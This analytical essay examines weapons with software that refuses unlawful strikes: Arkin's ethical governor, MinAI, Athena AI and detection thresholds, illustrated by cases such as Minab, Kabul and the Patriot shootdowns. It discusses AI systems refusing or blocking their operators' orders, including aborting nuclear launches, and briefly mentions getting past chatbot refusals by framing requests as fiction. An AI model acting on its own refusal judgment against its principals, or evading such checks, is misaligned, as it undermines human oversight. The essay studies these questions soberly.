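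The school locations that Galliott and Scholz would load into weapons might have done better at Minab, but not if they came from the planners' database, because the missile's list would then have repeated the mistake in its coordinates. The school was operating openly, so a separate list compiled from public maps and recent commercial pictures would have had a fair chance of including it. This differs from Kunduz, where the military needed only to use the list it already had.

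### Kabul, and people who arrive too late for the planners

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers the crew had watched him load held water. The crew fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

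Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. He also reported that the drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, although the child was easy to miss.

Nothing about the car marked it as protected. To refuse because Ahmadi was the wrong man, the missile would have needed better information about him than the people who had watched him all day had. It might have aborted on detecting the child if its designers had programmed it to. But the law does not forbid every attack that endangers a child. If the car really had held a bomb bound for the airport, the commander would have had to weigh the danger to the family against the danger to people at the gate. A military could still decide that its missiles should never hit a child they had detected, but that policy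 would be stricter than the law, and the military would have to accept that its missiles would refuse some lawful attacks.

The two minutes are a reason against putting the check in the missile. Software able to detect a child through the missile's seeker could have checked the drone's video for one before launch, when the crew still had time to hold fire and look again. A check in the missile becomes valuable when the situation at the target changes during the flight.

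On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge near Grdelica in Serbia, and a passenger train moved onto the bridge while the weapon was in the air. A committee that reported to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal put the death toll at ten or more. The officer guiding the weapon could see through its camera but noticed the train too late. Software might have diverted the weapon sooner, but only if it could recognise a train and still had somewhere harmless to steer. This is the strongest case for refusal in flight, because a database could not have shown that the train would be on the bridge when the weapon arrived.

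### Fire on one's own side

A weapon can hold fire to protect friendly troops only if it has their location. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, that his snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes and that his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

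To prevent this, the machine guns would have needed the position of every Ranger on the ridge, or a signal from each of them, and some way to hold fire when the barrel pointed towards one. Recognising a red cross would not have helped. Aircraft and missile batteries can carry such equipment, but a machine gun in the mountains generally does not, and its users might not want a device that locks it when a beacon drifts by thirty metres.

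Ramos, by contrast, wants people to keep the decision to kill in close combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge". But he also thinks the outcome might have been different if a system had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. Such a warning would have left the decision with him. His inputs all agreed, however, so the system would have helped only if it had used other data, such as the Rangers' own positions.

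Identification signals can protect civilians too. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their software might have detected the airliner's identification signal and prevented the launch. The ship's equipment received a civilian signal and recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported a military signal and a descent. A rule that acted on the recorded data could therefore have triggered an objection before the launch. It could not have established on its own that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can also transmit civilian signals.

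### The duty to take precautions

Grimal and Pollard base their legal case on the duty to take precautions, which includes the rule on cancelling attacks in Article 57(2)(b). The duty also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. The military manuals they survey mostly define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

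They then argue that if two weapons would achieve the same result, the attacker should choose the one likely to harm fewer civilians. Sometimes that will be a missile that checks its target again before impact and withdraws or destroys itself if it finds a hospital next to the target. In those cases, they argue, an attacker who has such a missile but uses a cruder one would breach the duty. A weapon that makes this check must also be able to refuse, since otherwise the check changes nothing.

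The argument is sound for a missile with no radio link, because it has nobody to warn. A weapon with a link could report what it found and leave the decision to a person, so the duty to check does not always lead to a power to refuse. Both weapons must also achieve the same result, and a commander can argue that they do not if a salvo of refusing missiles cannot exceed a 90% chance of success.

Grimal and Pollard accept that a commander may hold back scarce weapons. They imagine an infantryman with two grenades, one ordinary and one that assesses the danger to civilians before it explodes. He may save the second for the crowded town ahead. The duty also governs the choice among weapons a force already has, and it is a larger claim that a state must buy weapons that can refuse.

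A proposed test called "robot rules of engagement" would determine when a machine should refuse an order. The software authenticates the order, then checks whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken practicable precautions. Next, it compares the order with treaties, manuals and national rules, and checks for motives such as revenge.

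If the order fails, the machine can respond in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the person about the problem and allows a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order but will accept similar ones later. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones later.

Their flow chart misstates one of these questions, so a weapon programmed from it would apply the wrong test. The chart has the machine refuse if the value of the target is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, whereas the law forbids an attack if the harm to civilians is excessive in relation to that advantage.

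Grimal and Pollard try the test on four scenarios, starting with an anti-personnel mine. Its pressure plate works the same way under a soldier and a child, so the mine cannot refuse, and people must make every legal judgment before they lay it. They think the same is true of nearly all existing munitions.

The next example is a fighter pilot in a dogfight. The pilot's login authenticates the order to fire, but the aircraft's computer may detect that debris would fall on troops or civilians below, a danger the pilot has missed because of bad weather or a navigation error. It may also detect that the aircraft is inside a no-fly zone. The computer then warns the pilot or rejects the order. Grimal and Pollard concede that this slightly increases the pilot's risk. They do not quantify the increase, and it might be more than slight if the computer blocks a missile launch while an enemy is turning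 towards the pilot.

The third scenario comes closest to a knowingly unlawful order. An AI system in a command centre tells a humanoid robot to seize a block of buildings and obtain information about a coming attack "by any means necessary". The robot should ask what that means. It must refuse to torture anyone, even if its own country's doctrine permits the method, because doctrine may add detail to treaty obligations but may not weaken them. The paper's example is the United States under George W. Bush, when officials narrowed the definition of torture. The principle is good, but a government that has changed the definition in its manuals can also change it in the robot's software.

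In the last scenario, a president orders a nuclear strike during a war between two nuclear powers, and the order reaches a submarine commander and a general before communications fail. Grimal and Pollard want the check as high in the chain of command as possible, perhaps inside the "football", the case that holds the president's authorisation equipment. Once the order has gone to several crews, some may launch while others refuse.

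For the submarine, they recommend passive refusal, in which the machine warns and people decide. But they conclude that a machine "could, would, and should abort a nuclear launch" if the test raises any red flag. A navy could not write one specification that satisfied both.

In the dogfight, the machine helps because it has information the person lacks. A stored no-strike list would likewise have given the Kunduz gunship information its crew lacked. But at Minab, software that used the same database as the planners would have approved the strike.

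### Better information, and commanders who do not want to be stopped

The strike on Minab went wrong long before launch, so critics of refusal can fairly ask why anyone would leave the fix to the last four seconds. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts in the Pentagon's targeting software that told staff to verify old intelligence again. Officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency".

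The Pentagon had also cut the teams whose job is to foresee civilian harm. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, according to the Bloomberg findings in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff process targets, had reduced preparation from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir denied that its software was at fault, and later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the matter said the function had already found some anomalies.

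Repairs of this kind also have a military advantage over refusal. If staff correct the database before launch, the missile goes to a real target instead of detecting the error in flight and diverting to a field.

Research on earlier wars also suggests that the people and procedures behind a strike contribute to wrongful ones. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US military, has studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He distinguishes cases in which attackers mistake civilians for combatants from cases in which they hit a valid target and harm civilians nearby, and he considers misidentification a leading cause. In a study of air strikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011, which used classified military data, Lewis found that drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Drone crews could watch a place for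 hours, so long observation did not guarantee a correct judgment. He recommended better training.

Refusal is supposed to catch misidentification, but most people whom attackers mistake for fighters do not carry a protective sign such as a red cross. Suppose that 20 of every 100 wrongful strikes hit something with a sign or feature that software could recognise. If half the weapons have the software and it works three times in four, refusal prevents 100 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.75, or between seven and eight strikes. Even flawless software on every weapon would prevent no more than 20. If better data prevented a third of all wrongful strikes, it would stop about 33. Adding refusal would stop about five of the remaining 67, for a total of about 38.

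That sum depends most on the share of wrongful strikes with a recognisable sign. Investigators could estimate this share by reviewing past cases and recording what a camera at the target would have shown. A red-cross detector would probably have stopped none of the three strikes here, but a stored list of protected places would have stopped the Kunduz strike and perhaps the Minab strike.

But better information helps only if somebody uses it. At Kunduz the military had a correct list, and at Minab an analyst had noticed the change and the software had raised alerts. People in a hurry missed or bypassed all of it. A check inside the weapon still runs when the staff are tired or under pressure to hit a thousand targets in a day, but only as long as people in a hurry can't switch it off the way they bypassed the alerts.

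A commander who intends to commit a crime can choose a weapon that cannot refuse, such as an artillery shell. A government with the same intent can avoid buying weapons that refuse, or program them with rules that permit what it wants. Grimal and Pollard accept that each state would adapt their test to its own practice, and mention that some states may prefer machines that make sure people follow orders.

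Refusal is more effective against a criminal officer in an army that otherwise wants to obey the law. The ministry that buys the weapon can set rules that a captain in the field cannot change, and if every suitable weapon in his unit has those rules, he cannot switch to one without them.

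## How the weapon decides to refuse

If a ministry wants rules that its captains cannot change, it has to put them into software. Arkin's ethical governor stores its rules as written statements of law, which a program checks one by one. MinAI stores only a handful of rules, all about protected people, signs and places. A learned model has no written rules, and its refusals come from training on examples.

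One order illustrates the differences. A commander orders an armed drone to destroy a truck full of rockets 30 metres from a clinic with a red cross on its roof and patients inside. The truck is a lawful target, so the legality of the strike depends on precautions and proportionality.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin named his governor after the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the parts that carry them out. When the software proposes firing, the governor can allow the action, change it or block it.

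The US Army Research Office paid for the work. In his final report to the office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) called the result an artificial "conscience". In the project's online survey, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical participant was a young American or Western European man who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what soldiers or the public want.

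In the prototype, each rule is a record with several fields. They give the rule's type (a prohibition or an obligation to attack), its source, whether it is switched on, and a plain-English description that tells the operator why the governor blocked a shot. Another field contains the rule in a logical form that the program can evaluate. The rule protecting cultural property reads:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

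"Discriminated" means the software has identified the target with enough certainty. If both statements are true, the robot is not allowed to fire. Rules from the law of war stay in memory from one mission to the next, while the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when its forces may fire, change with each mission.

A separate module supplies the facts. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility", and recalculates them each time the robot proposes an action. The governor then works through four steps:

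1. It checks that the software has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the shot.
3. It looks for at least one obligation that applies, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If it finds none, the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. It searches for a way to attack that keeps civilian harm acceptably low.

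This scheme treats the commander's instructions as obligations and as limits on the mission. Prohibitions always outweigh obligations, so the robot refuses any order that conflicts with a prohibition, unless an operator uses the override that Arkin also designed.

In the fourth step, the program starts with the most effective weapon on board and tries different release points. It discards any that would break a prohibition, estimates the damage and casualties from the rest, and keeps the one with the lowest total. It then uses a table to find the limit on acceptable harm for the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 even a high amount. If the harm exceeds that limit, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if none passes, it refuses.

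Arkin's team described the table's values as purely hypothetical, but its structure is also a problem. Under the law, no level of importance makes unlimited civilian harm acceptable. A table that allows high damage at level 5 leaves most of the legal judgment to whoever assigned that level.

### What the prototype did

The team demonstrated the governor in 2009 in MissionLab, a robot simulator, and described two scenarios in detail. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 guided bombs patrolled an area with two zones where it could attack. For the demonstration, its control software proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified.

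In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which rule had stopped it. In the second, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. No rule prohibited the attack itself, but the governor rejected a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then found one that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die. The target was important enough to allow limited civilian harm, so the drone could attack.

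These runs tested how the weapon decides what to do after it identifies a target. The design assumes that software will one day identify targets accurately in battle, which the demonstration did not test.

The prototype's figures also produce a result for the truck beside the clinic, though both the figures and the result are invented. In the prototype, the GBU-12 has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. It damages buildings within about 150 metres, kills combatants within 300 and endangers civilians within 600. The Hellfire has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but it endangers civilians only within 6 metres.

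The governor evaluates the bomb first. It could aim the bomb 130 metres beyond the truck, which would leave the clinic standing, but the patients would still be well inside the 600-metre radius. If the governor counts them all as exposed and the truck's importance is 2, it rejects the bomb and fires a Hellfire instead. If somebody changes the 2 to a 5, it accepts the bomb despite the danger to the patients.

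### The argument against coded ethics

A rule in logical notation is less exact than it looks, because somebody had to choose how close "proximity" is and which buildings count as landmarks, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Arkin acknowledges such difficulties in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, where his list of "daunting problems remaining" includes translating treaties into a form that machines can use and telling combatants from civilians.

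Even if engineers solved those problems, some critics would object that a machine that follows every rule still lacks the soldier's freedom to spare a lawful target, a freedom Shany and Shereshevsky defend. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI adds that the soldier's motive hardly matters. A soldier may spare somebody out of compassion, confusion or a whim, and an autonomous weapon removes the moment when that could happen. The essay cites the philosopher Michael Walzer's accounts of soldiers who had a naked enemy in their sights.

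The ethical governor is open to this objection because of its third step. If its rules require it to engage enemy convoys and the other checks pass, it cannot let a convoy go.

Arkin replies that the machine need not be perfect, only more ethical than human soldiers. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He argues that a robot feels no anger and can hold its fire when unsure, since it does not need to protect itself.

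The survey is good evidence that soldiers under stress behave badly. But Arkin's comparison also requires the machine's error rate, which could not come from a simulation that assumed recognition worked. His stronger point against the critics is that soldiers use their discretion to kill civilians on a whim as well as to spare people. The critics' objection is much weaker against a weapon that can only refuse, because a person has already chosen the target and could have spared it, and the software can only add restraint.

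### MinAI and the case for fewer rules

Galliott and Scholz designed MinAI to cover only what is forbidden. Its software can only stop an attack that a person has ordered. It does not weigh obligations or choose a weapon or release point. A "maximally-just" AI, by contrast, has to work out everything that is permitted or required. Galliott and Scholz call the ethical governor the most advanced attempt at such an AI.

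Galliott and Scholz expect a weapon with fewer rules to make fewer errors, partly because each extra rule gives the software something else to interpret. If each rule independently blocked 1% of lawful attacks by mistake, three rules would block about 3% and twenty about 18%. Rules can also conflict, and Galliott and Scholz think the complex logic needed to settle conflicts is more likely to introduce fatal errors. They also doubt that a disposable weapon could carry the computing power the most ambitious designs would need.

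The consequences of a mistake differ too. If MinAI detects a cross that is not there, the target survives, but a governor that miscalculates a release point could drop a bomb on people whom the original order would have spared.

Giving the weapon fewer rules reduces false refusals but increases the number of unlawful attacks it will never refuse. MinAI leaves out proportionality, so it would not have counted the people in the simulated taxi and would not refuse the revenge attack on a village. Galliott and Scholz accept this because they present MinAI as the moral minimum and treat anything more ambitious as optional.

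A weapon running MinAI attacks the truck if the planners have marked the red cross as expected. Otherwise, it aborts only if the cross is inside the area that the strike will affect. With the Hellfire's invented radius of 6 metres, the clinic is outside that area and the attack proceeds. If an engineer has set a 50-metre circle for every warhead, the missile refuses an attack that may well be lawful, so the circle should depend on the warhead. Unlike the governor, MinAI cannot suggest a smaller weapon.

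In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) describe a system in which an attack goes ahead only if neither the operator nor the machine perceives anything protected. If the operator overlooks one hospital in ten and the machine one in five, and their errors are independent, both overlook only one in fifty. But smoke or darkness can mislead both at once, which makes the real figure worse. Either can also stop a lawful attack by mistake. The paper's table of errors leaves out the operator who recognises a hospital and wants to hit it anyway.

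Devitt and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a widely available neural network that draws labelled boxes around objects in a picture, to recognise the signs. On images of a mobile military hospital, it drew one box around a tent and another, inside the first, around a red cross. Software could then use a simple rule to infer that the cross was on the tent. In trials for the same programme, two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, tested whether such software could recognise surrender. The published examples include a person with a white flag and two people with their hands up, separated from a rifle. These examples show that recognition is possible but include no error rates.

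An infrared camera may miss a coloured emblem, but the law already allows for other signals. *A next generation protective emblem* lists lights, radio signals, radar beacons and flags visible in infrared. Devitt and colleagues propose a digital equivalent called Whiteflag, in which a hospital would send a signed message that smart weapons could receive, so the hospital would not depend on a missile's camera. The technology had reached level 5 on a nine-level readiness scale, so it worked in tests but still needed operational trials.

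### Athena AI and other detectors on trial

Athena AI, from an Australian company of the same name, is the best-documented product based on MinAI. It marks people and objects on an operator's screen but does not refuse anything, so the decision stays with the operator. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that detects protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender and injury. The software alerts the operator that a person or object is not a lawful target, and displays its confidence and the probability of blast damage.

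The system's developers started with scenarios written by a former military lawyer. They then held workshops with lawyers and ethicists to produce a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. This is the makers' own account, since Bornstein, who works for the company, and Scholz, who co-designed MinAI, co-wrote the paper. The paper carefully explains how the developers built the system but doesn't report how often it fails to recognize a red cross.

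The company's marketing puts more emphasis on speed. Athena AI's *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a one-page summary, lists faster targeting as the first benefit and better legal compliance as the second. In its slides, Skyborne (2023) shows Athena AI in development for the Cerberus GLH, a 10-kilogram drone that fires 40-millimetre rounds, and promises a shorter time between detecting a target and firing at it. A faster process could leave the operator less time to consider a warning.

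In an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein said that Australia's defence science agency had assessed Athena in an exercise with the specialists who direct air strikes from the ground. Civilians and protected people changed roles during the exercise, and he said the system led to "faster and more lawful decisions". This would be important evidence if he had given figures to support it. SightLine Applications, which makes video software for drones, has since bought the company. Defense Advancement, a trade site, calls Athena's technology "field-proven" but gives no detection rates.

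Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) have studied whether such labels change what people do. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, quoted one of them, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, on software that labels red crosses, red crescents and raised hands. A UNSW poster (2023) describes a trial in which actors performed scenes with weapons and protected symbols in front of a disabled remote-controlled gun.

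*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the later experiments, in which trainee officers, 54 in the first round and 27 in the second, watched short films and had to decide whether to shoot a person who produced a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or a phone. Some films had labels that imitated Athena's, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect in either round, even after the researchers blurred the films to make the labels more useful.

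The trainees made serious mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. In the clear films, the statistical model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera, so most trainees would have shot the person with the camera. They also remained confident when they were wrong.

This is some evidence for blocking an attack instead of just warning about it, since a warning protects nobody if the operator ignores it. But none of the films contained a protected sign, and an operator might respond differently to a "red cross" label than to a label for an object already in plain view. The trainees also knew that nobody would get hurt.

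### When nobody has written the rule

MinAI uses a learned detector, but an engineer can still read the rule that turns a detection into an abort. In a fully learned design, training also determines when the weapon refuses, and nobody writes a rule for which orders are acceptable. Engineers give a model many examples of orders or scenes, with the right response to each, and training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those responses.

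Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list the difficulties with such models. The models may have billions of adjustable numbers, so engineers struggle to tell which conditions caused a particular output. Their performance can drop quickly when the real world differs from the training data. A missile trained on pictures of hospitals with white roofs might refuse to attack any building with a white roof, and its designers might not discover the problem until the missile refused.

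A language model could refuse much earlier, while staff are still planning the strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) classifies AI weapons by whether machine learning helps with targeting, advising or decision-making. Under this classification, a language model that comments on a strike plan is advising, but one that must approve the plan before it can proceed is making decisions.

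The documented examples of this kind of refusal come from civilian chatbots, and whether a chatbot refuses can depend on how the request is worded. Some early models refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which only means stopping a program. Users have also obtained forbidden answers by presenting a request as fiction. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers.

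In a hypothetical planning cell, one officer asks the model to plan a strike on "a truck next to a clinic", and it refuses. Another asks for a strike on "a rocket carrier" at the same coordinates, and it produces the plan. If the request does not mention the clinic, the model can take the clinic into account only if it has access to a map or database. A standard form that requires a list of nearby protected sites would help, as would settings that remove the randomness, but neither would let anyone read the limits of the model's rule for refusing. The model may give a reason for a refusal, but that reason need not describe what caused it.

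One advantage of free text is that a language model can flag the motive if an officer writes that the village needs to be taught a lesson. The governor and MinAI have no input in which that motive would appear. Careful criminals would leave it out, but some would be careless enough to include it. Language models have also weakened the old objection that software cannot interpret a broadly worded rule. They can discuss how a rule of engagement applies to a new case, which the logic program of 2009 could not do, though their answers may be fluent and still wrong. The sensible arrangement is to use the language model to generate questions about the order and let only a written rule block it.

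### Responses short of a flat refusal

A weapon that detects a problem does not always have to abandon the attack. The designs offer different alternatives, and some of those below are possible extensions that the original designs do not specify.

| Response | Ethical governor | MinAI | Language model in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Blocks the shot and reports the rule | Stops the attack on detecting an unexpected protected sign | Declines to prepare the strike |
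| Divert | Chooses another weapon or release point | Could steer to a preset safe area | Could suggest another weapon or aim point |
| Delay | Can replan or manoeuvre for a better look | Possible for a drone that can circle, but not for a missile near impact | Could recommend waiting before launch |
| Ask | Can alert the operator to the problem | Possible only with a working link | Could ask whether the clinic is occupied |
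| Proceed and log | Could record its estimate of harm | Could record a sign it was told to expect | Could attach a warning to the plan |

Delay may be the best response to the truck, since the drone could follow it until it was well away from the clinic. The risk is that the crew fires the rockets first. A commander who expects that within minutes has good reason to attack now with the smallest suitable weapon, but the software could not judge how urgent the threat was from the truck's appearance or the cross on the roof.

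Asking brings that knowledge into the decision, but it takes up people's time. Suppose a headquarters attacks 1,000 targets in a day, as American forces did at the start of the campaign against Iran. If one order in 20 prompts a question that takes ten minutes to answer, the staff will spend more than eight hours answering questions. Under that pressure they may start approving everything, much as Pentagon officials bypassed the alerts before Minab.

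A missile in its last four seconds can only abort, divert or carry on. Diverting is safe only if the missile can reach empty ground, and in a dense town the nearest open space may be a school playground. Planners should therefore choose the safe area before launch, and the missile should abort early enough to reach it.

A weapon that logs a detection but attacks anyway has not refused, and the log does not protect the patients at the target. The log does show how often the rule would have stopped an attack. A military that distrusts its detector could start by only logging detections, then compare them with what investigators later find at the targets.

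## Setting the threshold when the weapon may misperceive

Software that detects red crosses outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the score at which the weapon refuses to strike. If it refuses at 0.2, it will spare nearly every hospital, but also many headquarters with red tarpaulins on their roofs. If it refuses only at 0.95, it will block few lawful strikes but hit some hospitals whose crosses are faded or half in shadow. Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but increases missed refusals, and reducing both requires a better detector or a better view.

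### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose a force orders 1,000 strikes and, unknown to its staff, 20 of the targets are protected. The detector flags 90% of the protected targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The weapons refuse 67 times, 18 of them rightly and 49 wrongly, so only 27% of the refusals are right. Most are wrong because lawful targets outnumber protected ones by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate on lawful targets produces more refusals than a 90% detection rate on protected ones.

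Those 67 refusals cut the number of strikes on protected targets from 20 to two, but blocked between two and three lawful strikes for each protected target spared. A commander who reviews the refusals may still decide that the detector is useless.

If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of lawful targets and still caught 90% of protected sites, about 65% of its refusals would be right. Raising the threshold alone would not achieve this, because the detector would then also catch fewer protected sites. The table compares three settings of one hypothetical detector with a better detector.

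| Setting | Protected targets spared, of 20 | Lawful strikes refused, of 980 | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (catches 95%, wrongly flags 15%) | 19 | 147 | 11% |
| Middle threshold (90%, 5%) | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| High threshold (70%, 1%) | 14 | 10 | 59% |
| Better detector (90%, 1%) | 18 | 10 | 65% |

The share of refusals that are right also depends on how common protected targets are where the force is fighting. With the middle setting, it rises to 67% in a town where 100 of the 1,000 targets are protected, and falls to about 3% in a desert tank battle where only two are. A buyer can learn very little from a supplier's figure for this share without knowing how common protected targets were in the test.

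### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the target is protected, given everything the staff knew and the weapon has detected. Let W be the cost of a wrongful strike and L the cost of losing a lawful one. If the weapon attacks, the expected cost is p × W. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. Refusing is cheaper when

p × W > (1 − p) × L,

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + W).

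If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as forgoing a lawful one, the weapon should refuse when the probability that the strike is wrongful exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should then refuse when the target is 95% likely to be lawful, so a detector can be worth having even if most of its refusals are wrong.

The engineer can also use the formula to choose a setting from the table. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds four right refusals and 39 wrong ones. About 9% of the extra refusals are right, which is above 4.8%, so the change is worth making. Lowering it again to the low threshold adds one right refusal and 98 wrong ones. Only about 1% of these extra refusals are right, which is below 4.8%, so the engineer should stop at the middle threshold.

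A ship's last defence against an incoming missile reverses the weights. If losing the ship is five times as bad as shooting down something protected, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. Even at the high setting, only 59% of refusals are right, and on these figures the captain would do better to switch the detector off. (A full airliner can carry as many people as a frigate, so the weighting itself is open to dispute.)

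One fixed threshold therefore cannot suit both weapons. With a threshold of 4.8%, the ship would hold its fire against many real missiles, and at 83% a cruise missile would continue towards a building that was more likely than not a hospital.

The formula works only if p is a real probability, and a neural network's score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such targets are protected. Engineers have to compare past scores with what the targets turned out to be, then adjust for how common protected targets are in the area. In the original example, the odds that a target is protected start at 1 to 49. A refusal requires odds of at least 1 to 20, so the detector's reading must be at least 2.5 times as likely from a protected target as from a lawful one. In the desert, the odds start at 1 to 499, so the reading must be at least 25 times as likely. A flag at the middle setting is 18 times as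 likely from a protected target as from a lawful one (90% against 5%). It therefore justifies a refusal in the original example but not in the desert.

The formula also assesses each strike separately, so it understates the damage when many weapons refuse at once. A force that loses 20 lawful strikes in one night can lose the battle, though the same loss spread over a month may hardly matter.

### Who should choose the weights

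Whoever sets the threshold also chooses the weights, even if nobody discusses them. If an engineer makes the weapon refuse at a 50% probability that the target is a hospital, because 50% seems a natural dividing line, the engineer has decided that bombing a hospital is exactly as bad as sparing a headquarters.

Commanders know best how much depends on a strike, but they also have a reason to set W too low. If a lawful strike fails, their own troops suffer, while the people in the hospital have no say in how W is set. Additional Protocol I narrows the choice by requiring attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house or school is in civilian use. It doesn't specify what percentage of doubt triggers these duties.

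It would be sensible for the government that buys the weapon to take legal advice and set the ratio of W to L for a few classes of mission before a war starts. Intelligence staff would supply local facts, such as how many clinics are in the area. The commander would choose the class of mission and answer for that choice. Some commanders will classify every strike as urgent, but there would be a record of their choices.

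### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait were using criteria that other people had chosen with no particular war in mind. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report on how people and the system worked together, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion of Iraq. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles. In the other two, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the crews shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

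By that count, 18% of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. The error rate is much lower when measured against all coalition sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%. The panel noted that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could kill someone.

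Because friendly aircraft so outnumber enemy missiles, a crew needs very strong evidence before firing, even when its own lives are at stake. As a rough illustration, if each sortie counts as one radar track, the odds that a track is friendly are about 4,600 to 1 before the crew considers what the radar shows. Under the ship's 83% threshold, the crew may fire only once those odds have dropped to 5 to 1. For that to happen, an enemy missile would have to be about 900 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce the radar reading.

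Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Since Iraq's air force was grounded, he said, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". He was right that an aeroplane was unlikely to be hostile, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not alone have saved the three airmen, because the software had classified their aircraft as missiles.

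The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004) attributed part of the problem to the criteria in the Patriot's computer. These were very broad because their designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

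The battery crew also lacked information that would have helped them identify the Tornado. The aircraft's encrypted identification system had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The operators had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

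Waiting is hard to recommend to people who believe a missile is heading for them. One of the Defense Science Board's recommendations, safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, would not require them to wait or the weapon to recognize the aircraft. A battery could refuse to fire at anything that flew down such a corridor at the agreed height and speed. The Tornado was following published return procedures, but the people who wrote them had not considered the batteries' positions. An enemy who learned the corridor could also use it, so planners would have to keep changing it.

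According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown the Army that the software misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the training did not mention it. Crews instead learned a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." A refusal rule with a known blind spot could reach the field in the same way.

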